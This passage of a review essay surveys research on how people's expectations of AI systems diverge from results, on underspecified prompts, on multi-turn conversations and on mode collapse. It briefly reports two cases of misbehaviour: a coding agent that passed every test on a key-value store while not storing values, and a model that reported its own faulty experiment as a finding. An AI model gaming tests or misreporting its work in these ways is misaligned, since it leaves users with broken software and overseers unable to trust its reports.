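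Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied these inferences across a much wider range of subjects. They asked people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them its answer to a different question, and asked again. After 18,972 such comparisons covering 79 tasks, they found that people generalise selectively. Most random pairs of questions produced no change. For example, a correct answer about a television sitcom would not affect anyone's confidence in the model's arithmetic. Wrong answers changed people's minds more often than right ones.

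Vafa and colleagues give an example of how a more capable model can produce worse results. One model can do only arithmetic. Another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which students learn first. A user who sees the first model fail at calculus will use it only for arithmetic and get every answer right. A user who sees the second succeed at multivariable calculus will trust it with all three subjects, and if she asks equally many questions on each, a third of the answers will be wrong.

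Vafa and colleagues then compared eight real models with people's expectations. For a user willing to rely on any answer that seemed more than 50% likely to be right, GPT-4 matched expectations best, scoring 0.569 on a scale from 0 to 1. For a user who required 99% confidence, GPT-4 came last. This reversal is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the scores at 99% ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392, and because the researchers estimated people's beliefs with a small language model trained on the survey responses.

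### Uneven capability

Dell'Acqua and colleagues called this unevenness the "jagged technological frontier" in a 2023 field experiment that gave management consultants access to GPT-4. The model substantially improved their work on some realistic tasks and made it worse on others that looked similar. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes areas of high competence and areas of high error, and points out that small changes in phrasing or formatting can move a request from one to the other. A high average score is therefore little help in predicting how well the system will handle a particular request.

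People are slow to form such a detailed picture. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that participants expected an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after they had seen evidence to the contrary. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) found a similar effect in controlled simulations, where impressions from one kind of task carried over to others. The paper attributes this to users forming one overall impression of the AI instead of a separate expectation for each subject. Someone impressed by a chatbot's fluent prose might then trust its facts too. The paper suggests that systems display their reliability separately for each kind of task.

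### Forecasts of the benefit

Users and organisations also have to predict how much an AI system will help them. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (Lobentanzer, 2026) reviews studies that compare these predictions with measured results. It mainly covers agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision.

In early 2025, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial in which sixteen experienced programmers worked on 246 real tasks in software projects they knew well. METR randomly chose whether they could use AI on each task. The programmers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, but they took 19% longer with it. Afterwards, they still believed that AI had cut their time by about 20%.

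The measured figure in this comparison is now out of date. METR (2026) published new estimates in February, the day before the date on Lobentanzer's review. In a second study, which began in August 2025, AI reduced the time taken by an estimated 18% for ten of the original programmers and 4% for 47 new ones. Both estimates are consistent with no effect, with ranges from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase for the original group and from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase for the new one.

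METR thinks the true savings were probably larger. Some programmers declined to join because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks for the same reason. The study therefore tended to miss the people and tasks with the most to gain from AI. METR considers a speed-up by early 2026 likely but calls its data very weak evidence of how large it is. The new figures do not show whether programmers' forecasts have become more accurate.

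People can also underestimate how much a system helps. Lobentanzer cites a trial of GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, in which all participants wrote the same small web server. Those with the assistant finished 56% faster but estimated their gain at only 35%. The task was self-contained, while METR's programmers had to fit new code into large existing projects.

In medicine, the review covers AI "scribes", which listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's notes. Microsoft advertised that its scribe, DAX, saved an average of five minutes per consultation. In a trial with 238 doctors, DAX had no significant effect on the time they spent writing notes, while a competing product, Nabla, reduced it by 9.5%. The doctors used the tools in only about a third of visits. In a separate study of 252 doctors, 86.5% thought their paperwork had become quicker, but the savings they perceived had no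 overall relationship to the measured changes. Like METR's programmers, they misjudged the benefit even after using the tools.

Lobentanzer attributes the shortfalls mainly to people using the tools less than planners assume, the time they spend checking and correcting the output, and forecasts that often use different measures from the trials. For example, a vendor's "minutes saved per encounter" might cover the whole consultation, while a trial counts only the time spent on the note.

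The review's general conclusion is weakened because it combines several kinds of expectation, including programmers' sincere forecasts and vendors' advertised savings, which are partly sales pitches. Some of its examples, such as a hospital model that estimates patients' risk of sepsis, are not generative agents. The findings on programmers and doctors are the most relevant here because they compare users' own beliefs with what happened to them.

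More recent self-reports are higher still. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Respondents gave lower estimates of how much AI increased the value of their work, with medians between 1.4 and 2 times depending on the question. Speed and value can differ because AI makes some low-priority tasks so quick that people start doing them. For example, a researcher might spend an hour building an interactive dashboard that would once have taken days, although the project hardly needed one.

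The median respondent put the value multiplier at 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026, and predicted 2.5 for March 2027. METR has reservations about these answers. Seven people gave at least two estimates of tenfold or more, and METR concluded that the two whose work it could inspect had overstated the gain. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. They may have been better calibrated or may have overcorrected. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so the survey may also overrepresent enthusiasts.

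### Will better models make predictions easier?

He and colleagues expect the two kinds of projection to change differently over time. Anthropomorphic projection is a mistake only while an AI's choices differ from human ones, so the error could shrink without people learning anything if future models choose more as people expect. That is far from certain, since the two larger models in the experiment were harder to predict than the two smaller ones. All four are old by the standards of late 2026, so their results can't establish how large the gap is for current systems.

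Self-projection should last longer because it does not depend on how good the AI is. If people with different tastes each expect a system to share their own, but it gives everyone the same response, most of them will be wrong. Tuning the system to the average person doesn't solve this, as the donor with θ = 1.2 shows.

A current model would solve nearly all of the school problems that GPT-3.5 got wrong, so people who expected it to fail the hard ones would underestimate it. But users give better models harder work, where results are still uneven. In Epoch's October tests, the leading models handled most coding well, yet one reported its own faulty experiment as a finding. A manager who had seen only the code would have had little reason to expect that. As failures become rarer, users get fewer chances to learn where they occur.

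Personalisation could make self-projection less of a mistake. A system that knew a donor's past gifts might lean toward her taste, as she already assumes it does. But He and colleagues doubt that this would end the problem, because people misjudge even their own future choices by assuming they will want what they want now. Their present wishes may also depend on circumstances the system cannot observe.

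## What happens to the requirements a prompt leaves out?

People's predictions also affect what they type. Someone who expects a system to fill in obvious details, as a competent human helper would, has little reason to spell them out. The resulting prompt is underspecified, meaning that it omits requirements the user cares about and that incompatible responses could all satisfy it as written. Researchers have tested which omissions a model can make up for by deleting known requirements from prompts and checking whether the outputs still satisfy them.

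### Why people leave requirements out

*What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a developer who builds a travel adviser by writing instructions for a language model. The developer tells the model to be friendly and casual, to ask about interests and dietary restrictions, and to avoid handling bookings. A user asks for a seven-day trip to China in July and receives a cheerful itinerary through Beijing, Xi'an and Shanghai. The instructions don't mention visas or weather, so the model may or may not warn about them. A traveller who gets no warning could book outdoor activities for a week of storms, or reach the border without a visa.

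A human travel agent would mention visa requirements without being asked. Developers tend to expect the same common sense from a model, so they start with a short prompt, read a few outputs and add an instruction whenever they see something wrong.

This method works badly for conditional requirements, which apply only in certain cases. The visa warning matters only for international trips, so a developer who tests the adviser only on weekend trips near home will never notice that it is missing. Yang and colleagues estimate how many outputs a developer would have to read to find such a gap. Suppose a requirement is relevant to 20% of requests, the model misses it half the time, and the developer always notices the omission. Each output then has a 0.2 × 0.5 = 10% chance of revealing the problem. The chance that n outputs all fail to reveal it is 0.9ⁿ, which first drops below 5% at n = 29, so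 the developer would need to read 29 outputs to be 95% sure of finding this one gap. They might have to start again after every change to the prompt or the model.

Users discover other requirements only when they react to a draft, as with the cover letter in ExpectBench, so even a careful first prompt would omit them.

### Sixty requirements, stated and omitted

To measure what models do with omitted requirements, Yang and colleagues compiled 20 plausible requirements for each of three tasks: giving travel advice, writing product descriptions and explaining code. They took some from prompts published by developers. To find others, they had GPT-4o brainstorm possible failures or look for faults in the outputs of smaller models. Three people then marked the requirements they considered important for each task, and the researchers kept those that at least one person had marked.

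Each test prompt stated 10 of the 20 requirements and omitted the rest. The selection rotated, so every requirement appeared in half of the prompts. A script or a language model then checked each output against all 20. A human reviewer agreed with the language model's verdicts 95.6% of the time.

The three models were GPT-4o, OpenAI's small reasoning model o3-mini, and Meta's Llama 3.3, all from 2024 or early 2025. When a prompt omitted a requirement, the rate at which the models satisfied it fell by 22.6% on average and by 93.1% in the worst case. Still, in 41.1% of cases, the models satisfied the omitted requirement at least 98% of the time.

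| Omitted requirements | Share satisfied at least 98% of the time |
|---|---|
| Format | 70.7% |
| Content | 39.9% |
| Style | 32.0% |
| Apply to every request | 53.2% |
| Apply only in certain cases | 22.9% |
| All | 41.1% |

The models often opened with a summary or avoided special characters without being told to. Yang and colleagues suggest that post-training has already built in such format requirements because they are nearly universal. A warning about the weather is harder to anticipate because it depends on the destination and the season. Only five of the 60 requirements concerned format, though, so the 70.7% figure is based on a small sample. The 22.9% figure for conditional requirements is, if anything, too high, because the checker automatically passed any output to which the condition did not apply.

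Developers were not good at telling which instructions a model needed, and mostly wrote down what the models would have done anyway. The models satisfied 65.2% of the requirements taken from published prompts even when the test prompt omitted them. Only 14.3% of those requirements were conditional, compared with 40% of the full set.

The overall figure depends on the tasks. When Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment with health advice and lesson plans, models reliably satisfied only 25.1% of omitted requirements. A satisfied requirement also may not be something the user wants. For example, the travel list included a section of safety advice for people travelling alone, which a family of five would not want.

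### Defaults that change after an update

When a prompt omits a requirement, whether the output meets it depends on the model's default behavior, which may change in a new version. Yang and colleagues compared three versions of GPT-4o from 2024 and three generations of Llama 3. After an update, 5.9% of omitted requirements became more than 20% less likely to be satisfied, almost twice the rate for stated ones. The August version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely than the May version to produce text that a reader could easily skim.

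A requirement left out of a prompt is still met after a model update only if the new default happens to match the old one. A shop that has always received skimmable product descriptions, for example, has no reason to ask for them, and after an update the same prompt could start returning dense paragraphs. Stating the requirement would at least make it part of the text the new model processes.

### Why not state everything?

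The models satisfied a requirement 98.7% of the time when it was the only one in the prompt. When the prompt listed 19, the average fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama 3.3. Some requirements conflicted, such as explaining code to beginners and giving a full account of the libraries it depends on. But the models also followed some requirements less often when there was no obvious conflict. GPT-4o became 81.3% less likely to follow an instruction to use analogies and examples, apparently because it was one item in a long list.

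A prompt with many requirements can still work better than one with few. In the tests on health advice and lesson plans, models satisfied 78.5% of requirements when the prompt stated 19 of them, but only 59.5% of those that a prompt omitted. Each added requirement can make the model less likely to satisfy the others, so it makes little sense to include instructions the model would follow anyway.

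Yang and colleagues wrote a program that tries different combinations of requirements and keeps the one that produces the best outputs. For Llama 3.3, it raised the average satisfaction rate by 3.8% and shortened the prompts by more than 40%. The program needs an automatic check for every requirement. A company might build these checks for a product, but a person asking for a wedding toast won't.

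### Adding the details later

Most people deal with a missing detail by sending another message. Yang and colleagues therefore consider omissions less serious for ordinary users than for developers, because a user needs only one satisfactory response by the end of the conversation.

In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) found that supplying missing requirements in later messages often fails to repair an incomplete prompt. They took roughly 100 complete instructions for each of six tasks, including writing Python functions, querying databases and solving school mathematics problems, and split each instruction into pieces. In one problem, Josh buys a house for $80,000 and spends $50,000 on repairs, which increase its value by 150%. In the split version, the user first asks only how much profit Josh made on his home, then gives the price, the repairs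 and the increase in value in separate messages. A language model played the user and revealed at most one piece per message.

The researchers tested 15 models, the strongest from early 2025, and ran each conversation ten times. Models performed 39% worse on average when the instruction was split across a conversation than when they received it complete. The wording of the pieces explains little of the drop, because models that received all the pieces as a list in one message kept 95.1% of their original performance. The drop occurred even though the scoring favoured the split version, in which a model could answer several times and only its best attempt counted.

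To find out whether the models had lost ability or consistency, Laban and colleagues looked at how scores varied across the ten runs. They define aptitude as the 90th-percentile score, which represents a good run, and unreliability as the distance between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Splitting the instruction reduced aptitude by 16% on average but increased unreliability by 112%. The scores of Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the best models in the test, show the difference:

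| | Good run (90th percentile) | Bad run (10th percentile) | Unreliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete instruction | 83 | 70 | 13 |
| Split instruction | 71 | 20 | about 50 |

The model could still do most of the tasks when the details arrived one at a time, but users could no longer rely on it to do them.

Much of the trouble comes from models answering too early. A model that does not yet know the cost of the repairs may assume a figure and produce a complete solution. That solution becomes part of the text the model processes next, and later responses tend to build on it even after the user supplies the real figure. The two reasoning models did no better than the others. Their responses were 33% longer on average, and longer responses tended to contain more assumptions.

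Simple fixes helped only a little. A system prompt warning that details might arrive later improved performance by about 1%. Minimizing the randomness in the model's word choices still left a gap of about 30 points between good and bad runs, because a small difference in an early response can change all the later ones.

In the study's preprint, Laban and Hayashi (2025) report that GPT-4o averaged 93.0 on four of the tasks with complete instructions and 59.1 with split ones. Restating every detail in a final message raised the score only to 76.6, although the same details in a fresh conversation produced 90.9. The early mistakes evidently kept affecting the model's answers after it had all the information. Laban and Hayashi therefore advise users to ask the model to consolidate everything they have told it and then paste the result into a new chat.

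The drop appears when each new detail affects the whole answer, as it does for Josh's profit. By contrast, GPT-4o translated a document just as well when the text arrived two sentences at a time, since a new sentence rarely changes the translation of the earlier ones.

The experiment covered only tasks with a fairly definite standard of success, so it doesn't show whether the quality of a toast would drop in the same way. Laban and colleagues think real conversations probably go worse than their simulated ones, in which the user always supplies every necessary detail and never gives up.

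### Results on newer models

According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team repeated the test on newer models and found that the average drop had shrunk from 39% to 33%. Performance improved most on Python tasks, where some models lost only 10% to 20%.

Real users also change their minds. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) simulates users who reveal details gradually, revise them and move on to related tasks. A user might ask for a restaurant in New York, change the location to Brooklyn and then ask to book a table. After six such changes, GPT-5.5's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 99.0% to 80.5%. On repairs to real software, its accuracy fell only from 86% to 80%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell from 86% to 84%. There were only 50 software tasks, so GPT-5.5 completed three fewer and Gemini one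 fewer. Three other models scored zero on the software tasks, at least partly because they used up the 100 tool calls allowed per turn.

In *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) report a much larger loss. They tested eight models in September 2026, including GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and some small models. Average accuracy fell from 91.7% with a complete instruction to 55.4% with a split one. Accuracy again fell least on code, where GPT-5.6 Luna dropped from 96% to 93% and Claude Sonnet 5 from 97% to 88%. In mathematics, Claude Sonnet 5 fell from 95% to 65%.

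Some of this loss may come from the test itself. On the split database tasks, five of the eight models scored either 42% or 43%, although they ranged from a model with 26 billion parameters to Claude Sonnet 5. Such different models would be unlikely to score so similarly unless something in the tasks or the scoring capped their results. The test also counted only the final response, whereas Laban and colleagues counted the best one.

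Chen and colleagues' comparisons between kinds of conversation are more informative. In one version, a user who is buying four bags suggests changing to two and then decides to keep four. The task stays the same, but reversals like this lowered accuracy by a further 8.1 percentage points on average. Of the newly incorrect responses, 60% included the rejected detail, apparently because the models treated it as a request. Accuracy fell by 4.4 points even when the user only asked two neutral questions about an existing requirement.

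Training can recover much of the loss. *Found in Conversation* (2026) describes a method that trains models to hold back while details are still arriving, then match the answer they would give if the whole request came in one message. The paper reports that this raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, from 44.7% to 71.7% on instructions split across messages.

### Guessing or asking

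A model that lacks a detail can also ask for it, and in some settings models already do this fairly often. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) examined conversations in which assistants used document search to answer split questions. The assistants attempted an answer in 44.2% of their turns and asked for clarification in 40.7%.

Whether the model should ask a question instead of guessing depends on how likely the guess is to be wrong and how much time a wrong guess would waste. Suppose the woman with the wedding toast needs two minutes to read and correct an unsuitable draft, but only 15 seconds to answer a question that would prevent it. Asking saves her time on average if the model would otherwise guess wrong more than one time in eight (15 ÷ 120). If a wrong guess would waste an afternoon of work, the question is worthwhile even when the risk is small.

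The calculation assumes that the model asks about something that matters. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows why this is difficult. A physiotherapist and a patient might both ask how to treat lower back pain, but the physiotherapist wants anatomical detail and the patient wants plain instructions. In the researchers' tests, each problem had 15 possible preferences to ask about, but a typical user cared about only two to four, so a question chosen at random would usually be wasted. Bose and colleagues cite an earlier evaluation in which 29% of models' attempts to find out users' preferences led to a response that suited the user less well than a generic one.

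Their own method, CAPE, chooses its questions using patterns in other people's preferences. For instance, people who want detailed explanations often want worked examples too. CAPE starts with these correlations and, after each answer, updates its estimates of all the user's preferences, including those it has not asked about. It then chooses the question predicted to most reduce the uncertainty in those estimates. After five questions, it passes the predicted preferences to GPT-4.1, which writes the response.

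With CAPE asking the questions, responses to medical, mathematical, social and common-sense problems scored 80.8% for alignment with users' preferences, compared with 68.5% for a questioner trained by reinforcement learning. CAPE also followed up better. When two users answered the same question differently, it changed its next question 39% to 62% of the time, compared with 0% to 28% for the other system.

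These gains were measured with simulated users who answered every question without losing patience, and the alignment score does not count the time spent answering. Five questions may be reasonable before a medical explanation, but they would irritate someone who wanted a quick definition. Bose and colleagues also tested preferences about how to explain a problem, and these are easier to list in advance than the facts a toast might need.

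Asking questions can also spread the requirements over several messages, a situation in which models get lost. CAPE avoids this by giving GPT-4.1 all its findings at once, much as a user does by consolidating a conversation and starting a new one. An ordinary chatbot that asks five questions and then answers in the same conversation would lack that protection.

### Coding agents and unwritten requirements

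Wrong guesses have worse consequences when an AI agent writes, tests and revises software for hours without supervision. The agent usually works until its code passes a set of tests, which can cover only the requirements somebody thought to include.

*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent asked to speed up a key-value store, a simple database that saves a value under a name and returns it on request. The agent's version handled six times as much traffic and passed every correctness test, but it did not store the values. The test data followed a predictable pattern, so the program recalculated each value when a request came in. The written requirements did not include a rule that the database must keep whatever its users put into it, and Krentsel and colleagues admit that this had not occurred to them.

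This failure differs from the missing visa warning. Any programmer knows that a database must store data, and a capable model could presumably state that rule if asked. But the agent was searching for anything that would improve its measured speed, and leaving the rule out allowed a shortcut. Better guesses about what people want would not necessarily prevent it.

Krentsel and colleagues use the term "requirement gap" for the difference between what people want and what they have written down. Omission is only one source of the gap. An instruction to prioritise important customers may mean different things to the network and billing teams. A speed target can conflict with a rule to encrypt every request, and a requirement that was right last year may no longer suit the product.

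They argue that, in general, nobody can prove that this gap is closed. People find it easier to judge a result than to state the rule behind their judgement, and they often discover what they want by using the software. For example, a company might see an agent issue its first four-figure refund and only then realise that a person should approve large ones. Even a mathematical proof that the code meets its written requirements cannot show that the requirements are complete.

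This argument is about what is possible in principle and includes no estimate of how often the gap causes harm. Much improvement is still possible, because people can add requirements to the tests as they discover them. Krentsel and colleagues propose a second loop around the agent's own cycle of writing and testing. In this loop, people limit the damage that new software can do, watch how it behaves in use, and revise the requirements or tests when they reject the result. The agent then tries again. As code becomes easier to produce, Krentsel and colleagues expect the human judgement this requires to become one of the main bottlenecks.

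## Why do systems return typical or plausible answers?

When a prompt leaves a choice open, the system's output distribution determines the choice. People hope for variety when many responses would do equally well, as with a joke or a story. When a request has one right answer, they hope to get it or to be told that the system doesn't have it. Systems often meet neither hope. Ten requests for a story may produce the same heroine several times, and a question about an obscure person's birthday may produce a precise but false date.

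In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) repeatedly asked a model for a short story beginning "Without a goodbye". In all three stories they print, a woman called Elara has vanished from the life of a man called Liam, and her side of the bed is cold. Each story is competent, and someone who asked only once would have little to complain about. Researchers call this lack of variety mode collapse, which means that a model's outputs concentrate on a few responses when many would be suitable.

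### How a taste for the familiar narrows the output

Zhang and colleagues trace part of mode collapse to the people who compare responses during post-training. Psychologists have found that people tend to like what they have met before, and that they judge text that is easy to process as truer and better. Zhang and colleagues therefore propose that raters have a typicality bias, meaning that they favour the more familiar of two equally good responses. The base model's probability serves as their measure of familiarity, because a base model learns which text is common. Leaving out a noise term, a reward learned from such raters would be:

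reward = usefulness + α × log(base probability)

Here α is the strength of the bias. The reweighting formula multiplies each base probability by e^(β × reward), so the familiarity term contributes a factor of e^(αβ × log(base probability)). That factor equals the base probability raised to the power αβ. Before rescaling, the result is:

trained probability ∝ (base probability)^(1 + αβ) × e^(β × usefulness)

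If several responses are equally useful, the last factor is the same for all of them and cancels out. Suppose a base model can write three equally useful toasts, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If α and β are both 1, the power is 2. The squared probabilities are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, and dividing each by their sum, 0.38, gives the new probabilities. Increasing β to 3, with α still 1, makes the power 4.

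| Toast | Base probability | After training, power 2 | After training, power 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most familiar | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.87 |
| Less familiar | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| Least familiar | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

If a stock toast starts out nine times as likely as an equally useful fresh one, it stays nine times as likely without the bias toward familiar responses. With the bias and a power of 2, it becomes 81 (9²) times as likely. The effect is strongest in creative work, where many responses are about equally good and familiarity determines which one is favored.

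To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. Across 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, raters tended to find the more probable response more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 using probabilities from the base model Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 using those from another base model, GLM 4.5, each with a margin of 0.07.

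The bias is therefore clearly above zero in this dataset, but some of it may be justified, because helpfulness includes clarity and a more probable response may be easier to follow. The estimates also use the average log probability per token, while the formula uses the probability of the whole response, so inserting 0.57 into the formula would not show how much a particular model's outputs will narrow.

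### Other causes of mode collapse

Typicality bias in comparisons can't be the whole explanation, because much of the narrowing happens before a model learns from comparisons. Zhang and colleagues measured the variety of poems written by Tülu 3, a model whose developers have released versions from each stage of training. On their scale, 0% means that all the poems have the same meaning and 100% means that they are unrelated. The base model scored 45.4%. The score fell to 20.8% after fine-tuning on example responses, and to 10.8% after training on preferences between responses. About 70% of the drop came from the fine-tuning.

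Training examples may be partly responsible for typical answers. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) cites a study that traced one model's recurring stories about a man called Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in its post-training data. *The Price of Format* (Yun, An and colleagues) found that the markers separating the user's turn from the assistant's in a chat also make responses more alike, even when the system chooses words with high randomness.

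### Asking for several answers at once

Zhang and colleagues' remedy, verbalized sampling, needs no retraining. The user asks for, say, five responses and the probability of each. Their explanation is that a collapsed model gives the most typical response to any prompt. For a request for a joke about coffee, that is one stock joke, but for a request for five jokes with probabilities, it is a spread of jokes, which can resemble the variety the base model learned. When the method was used with the prompt "Without a goodbye", the responses included a friend's curt email about moving to Patagonia, the death of the last star in the universe, and a DJ collapsing in the middle of a song.

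In tests of creative writing, the method produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety as ordinary prompting. Zhang and colleagues also asked people to rate pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| Task | One response per request | Five per request | Five per request, with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

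Nearly all of the gain for jokes came from asking for five at once, while almost all of the gain for stories came from the probabilities.

*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found less benefit from asking for probabilities. It measured how many of the valid answers to simple questions a model could list. When allowed up to 100 answers, GPT-4o covered 92.8% of them after a plain request for all the answers, but only 77.6% with Zhang and colleagues' original prompt. A small Llama model covered 92.4% with the plain request and 89.3% with the original prompt. So a plain request seems better for listing facts, while asking for probabilities may help with stories and poems.

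The woman who wanted a wedding toast could use either version, since reading five drafts takes little longer than reading one. But varied drafts won't supply what her prompt left out, so all five could contain no true details about her sister.

### Describing a distribution without sampling from it

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) show in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* that a model that can list varied responses with their probabilities often can't pick one at random when asked. They told GPT-4o to choose A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, and asked for one choice per call. It chose A in all 200 calls. When they asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it returned 42 in 78% of calls. When they ruled out 42, it returned 37 in 52% of calls.

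Making the sampling more random would not fix this. The setting that controls randomness, called temperature, divides the gaps between the model's scores for different tokens. In some of Jang and colleagues' tests, the top two options were at least 14 apart on a logarithmic scale, which makes the leading option at least 1.2 million times as likely as the next. Odds of 70 to 30 correspond to a gap of 0.85. Shrinking a gap of 14 to that size would require a temperature of about 17, but the maximum setting is 2.

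Post-training makes the problem worse. Jang and colleagues compared three base models with their tuned versions on five target distributions. They measured total variation distance, which is the share of probability that would have to move for the outputs to match the target.

| Model family | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.20 | 0.54 |

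Mistral's developer says it post-trained the model by fine-tuning on examples, without reinforcement learning, which is further evidence that raters' preferences are only one cause. In the OLMo 2 family, the distance grew at every stage of post-training, from 0.24 to 0.44, but extra pre-training on code did not increase it for Qwen. Jang and colleagues point out that if training scores each response separately, the optimal strategy is to always repeat the best one. However, the base models were also poor samplers, and this comparison covered only small models.

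Surveys are a better test of whether a model can describe a distribution than a prompt that states a 70/30 split, which the model can simply repeat. Some researchers use language models as stand-ins for survey respondents, so they need the answers to vary as people's do. Jang and colleagues gave GPT-4o 100 opinion questions from Pew Research Center surveys. They first asked each question of 100 personas, imaginary people described by age, sex, race, education, income and party. The distance between the combined answers and the real ones was 0.46. It fell to 0.22 when they instead used a single request to estimate how the population would answer. When they put the same question to the same persona 50 times, 57% of the persona–question pairs gave the same answer every time.

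Jang and colleagues varied the wording of the question, the order of the options and the position of the persona in the prompt, which reduced the distance from 0.46 to 0.36 at no extra cost. This approach is for researchers who need an answer from each persona.

Newer models have the same weakness. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models by telling them to choose at random between equivalent options, repeating each test 50 times with reasoning switched off. The choices were scored on an index that is 1 for an even spread and 0 when the choice never changes. On English text, Kimi K2.5 scored 0.78, GPT 5.1 scored 0.60 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.11. Some models' scores varied greatly by language, with Kimi's falling to 0.18 in Chinese.

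The distribution a model describes can also be wrong. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026) asked nine models how likely various travellers were to choose each of 300 American airports. Each model's top choices settled quickly over repeated requests, but they differed from one model to another. Llama models of different sizes produced the same top five destinations in fewer than 13% of cases. A consistent estimate from one model is therefore weak evidence of what real travellers would do.

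### Elara, Elias and the effect of a ban

Character names make mode collapse easy to measure. Mozo Quesada and colleagues had 20 models write 44,782 stories in four languages and compared ways of reducing repetition. With ordinary prompts, a model's most common name accounted for more than a fifth of its named characters on average. The chance that two characters drawn from a model's stories shared a name was 7.3%. Real-world popularity doesn't fully explain this repetition. In French, Léo was the most common name in both the stories and the official register of births, but it made up 16.6% of the characters and only 0.7% of the births.

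Telling models to avoid clichéd names made no significant difference. Banning each model's 20 most common names reduced repetition overall, but other names became common, such as Hemlock in the output of Gemma, a Google model. Llama 3.3 had rarely named its characters, but after it received a list of banned names, it called 78 characters Zorvath. The bans also made names less realistic. The share of English names that appear in American birth records fell from 52% to 20%.

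Mozo Quesada and colleagues had more success by separating the choice of names from the writing. The model writes a story with blanks for the names, then proposes five sets of names with probabilities. A separate program counts the names used in earlier stories and, in the strictest version, rejects any set containing an overused name. This reduced the chance of a shared name to 0.4% and kept 44% of the English names realistic, but it used 3.3 times as many tokens. Most of the improvement came from the blanks and the five proposals, which cut repetition by 89% without the counter.

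Readers may not care much about the repetition. Three people compared a small set of these stories with ordinary ones without knowing which were which. They found the new names more natural in six of the eight pairs where a majority had a preference, which could easily be chance. They also read the stories only in pairs, and repetition is most obvious to someone who sees hundreds of stories, such as a magazine editor. The writer of any one story may never notice it.

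### Predictions that cluster around the average

Numerical predictions can also vary too little. In *Variance reduction in output from generative AI*, Xie and Xie (2025) asked ChatGPT to predict the 2004 incomes of 6,041 Americans in a long-running survey. When ChatGPT had only each person's age, race and gender, its predictions varied far less than the real incomes, because it gave people with the same characteristics nearly the same figure. The predictions varied more when Xie and Xie added each person's occupation, and then their income in earlier years.

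Suppose two clerks earn $20,000 and $40,000, and two engineers earn $60,000 and $80,000. Someone guessing each income without knowing the occupations minimizes the average squared error by guessing $50,000 every time, so the guesses have no variance. Someone who knows the occupations minimizes it by guessing $30,000 for each clerk and $70,000 for each engineer.

| | Guesses | Variance (in thousands of dollars, squared) |
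|---|---|---|
| Nothing known | 50, 50, 50, 50 | 0 |
| Occupation known | 30, 30, 70, 70 | 400 |
| Actual incomes | 20, 40, 60, 80 | 500 |

The missing 100 is the variance within each occupation. Further details about each person could recover some of it.

Xie and Xie call this regression toward the mean and consider it inevitable, because a model with a finite number of parameters cannot represent every difference between people. But that limit isn't needed to explain the guesses in the example. A cautious human forecaster would make the same guesses, and they are the right ones for someone who wants a small error on each person. They mislead only a user who assumes the set of predictions shows how incomes are distributed.

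Xie and Xie found a similar pattern in text when they had ChatGPT write 2,000 abstracts of scientific papers from varying amounts of information. The abstracts were most alike when ChatGPT received only the subject, and approached the variety of the originals only when it received the full abstract to polish. Text written from an underspecified prompt therefore tends to resemble other people's, as well as miss the user's requirements. *Evaluating the statistical realism of LLM-generated social science data* (2026) tested 15 models against seven surveys and also found that models given few details reduce real differences between people to simplified types.

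### Models that vary too much

Some language models give answers that vary too much rather than too little, so low variety is not a fixed property of these models. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) divided how often two responses from a model match by how often two people's responses match. If the model's responses match 80% of the time and people's match 40% of the time, the ratio is 2. A ratio above 1 means the model's responses have too little variety, and a ratio below 1 means they have too much.

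Skobelev and colleagues tested four small models on three social surveys. Three of the models had typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, while the fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, started close to 1. The researchers then had the models write programs and measured how similar the programs' structures were. Programs from both Gemma models varied less than those written by human programmers, while programs from both Qwen models varied more.

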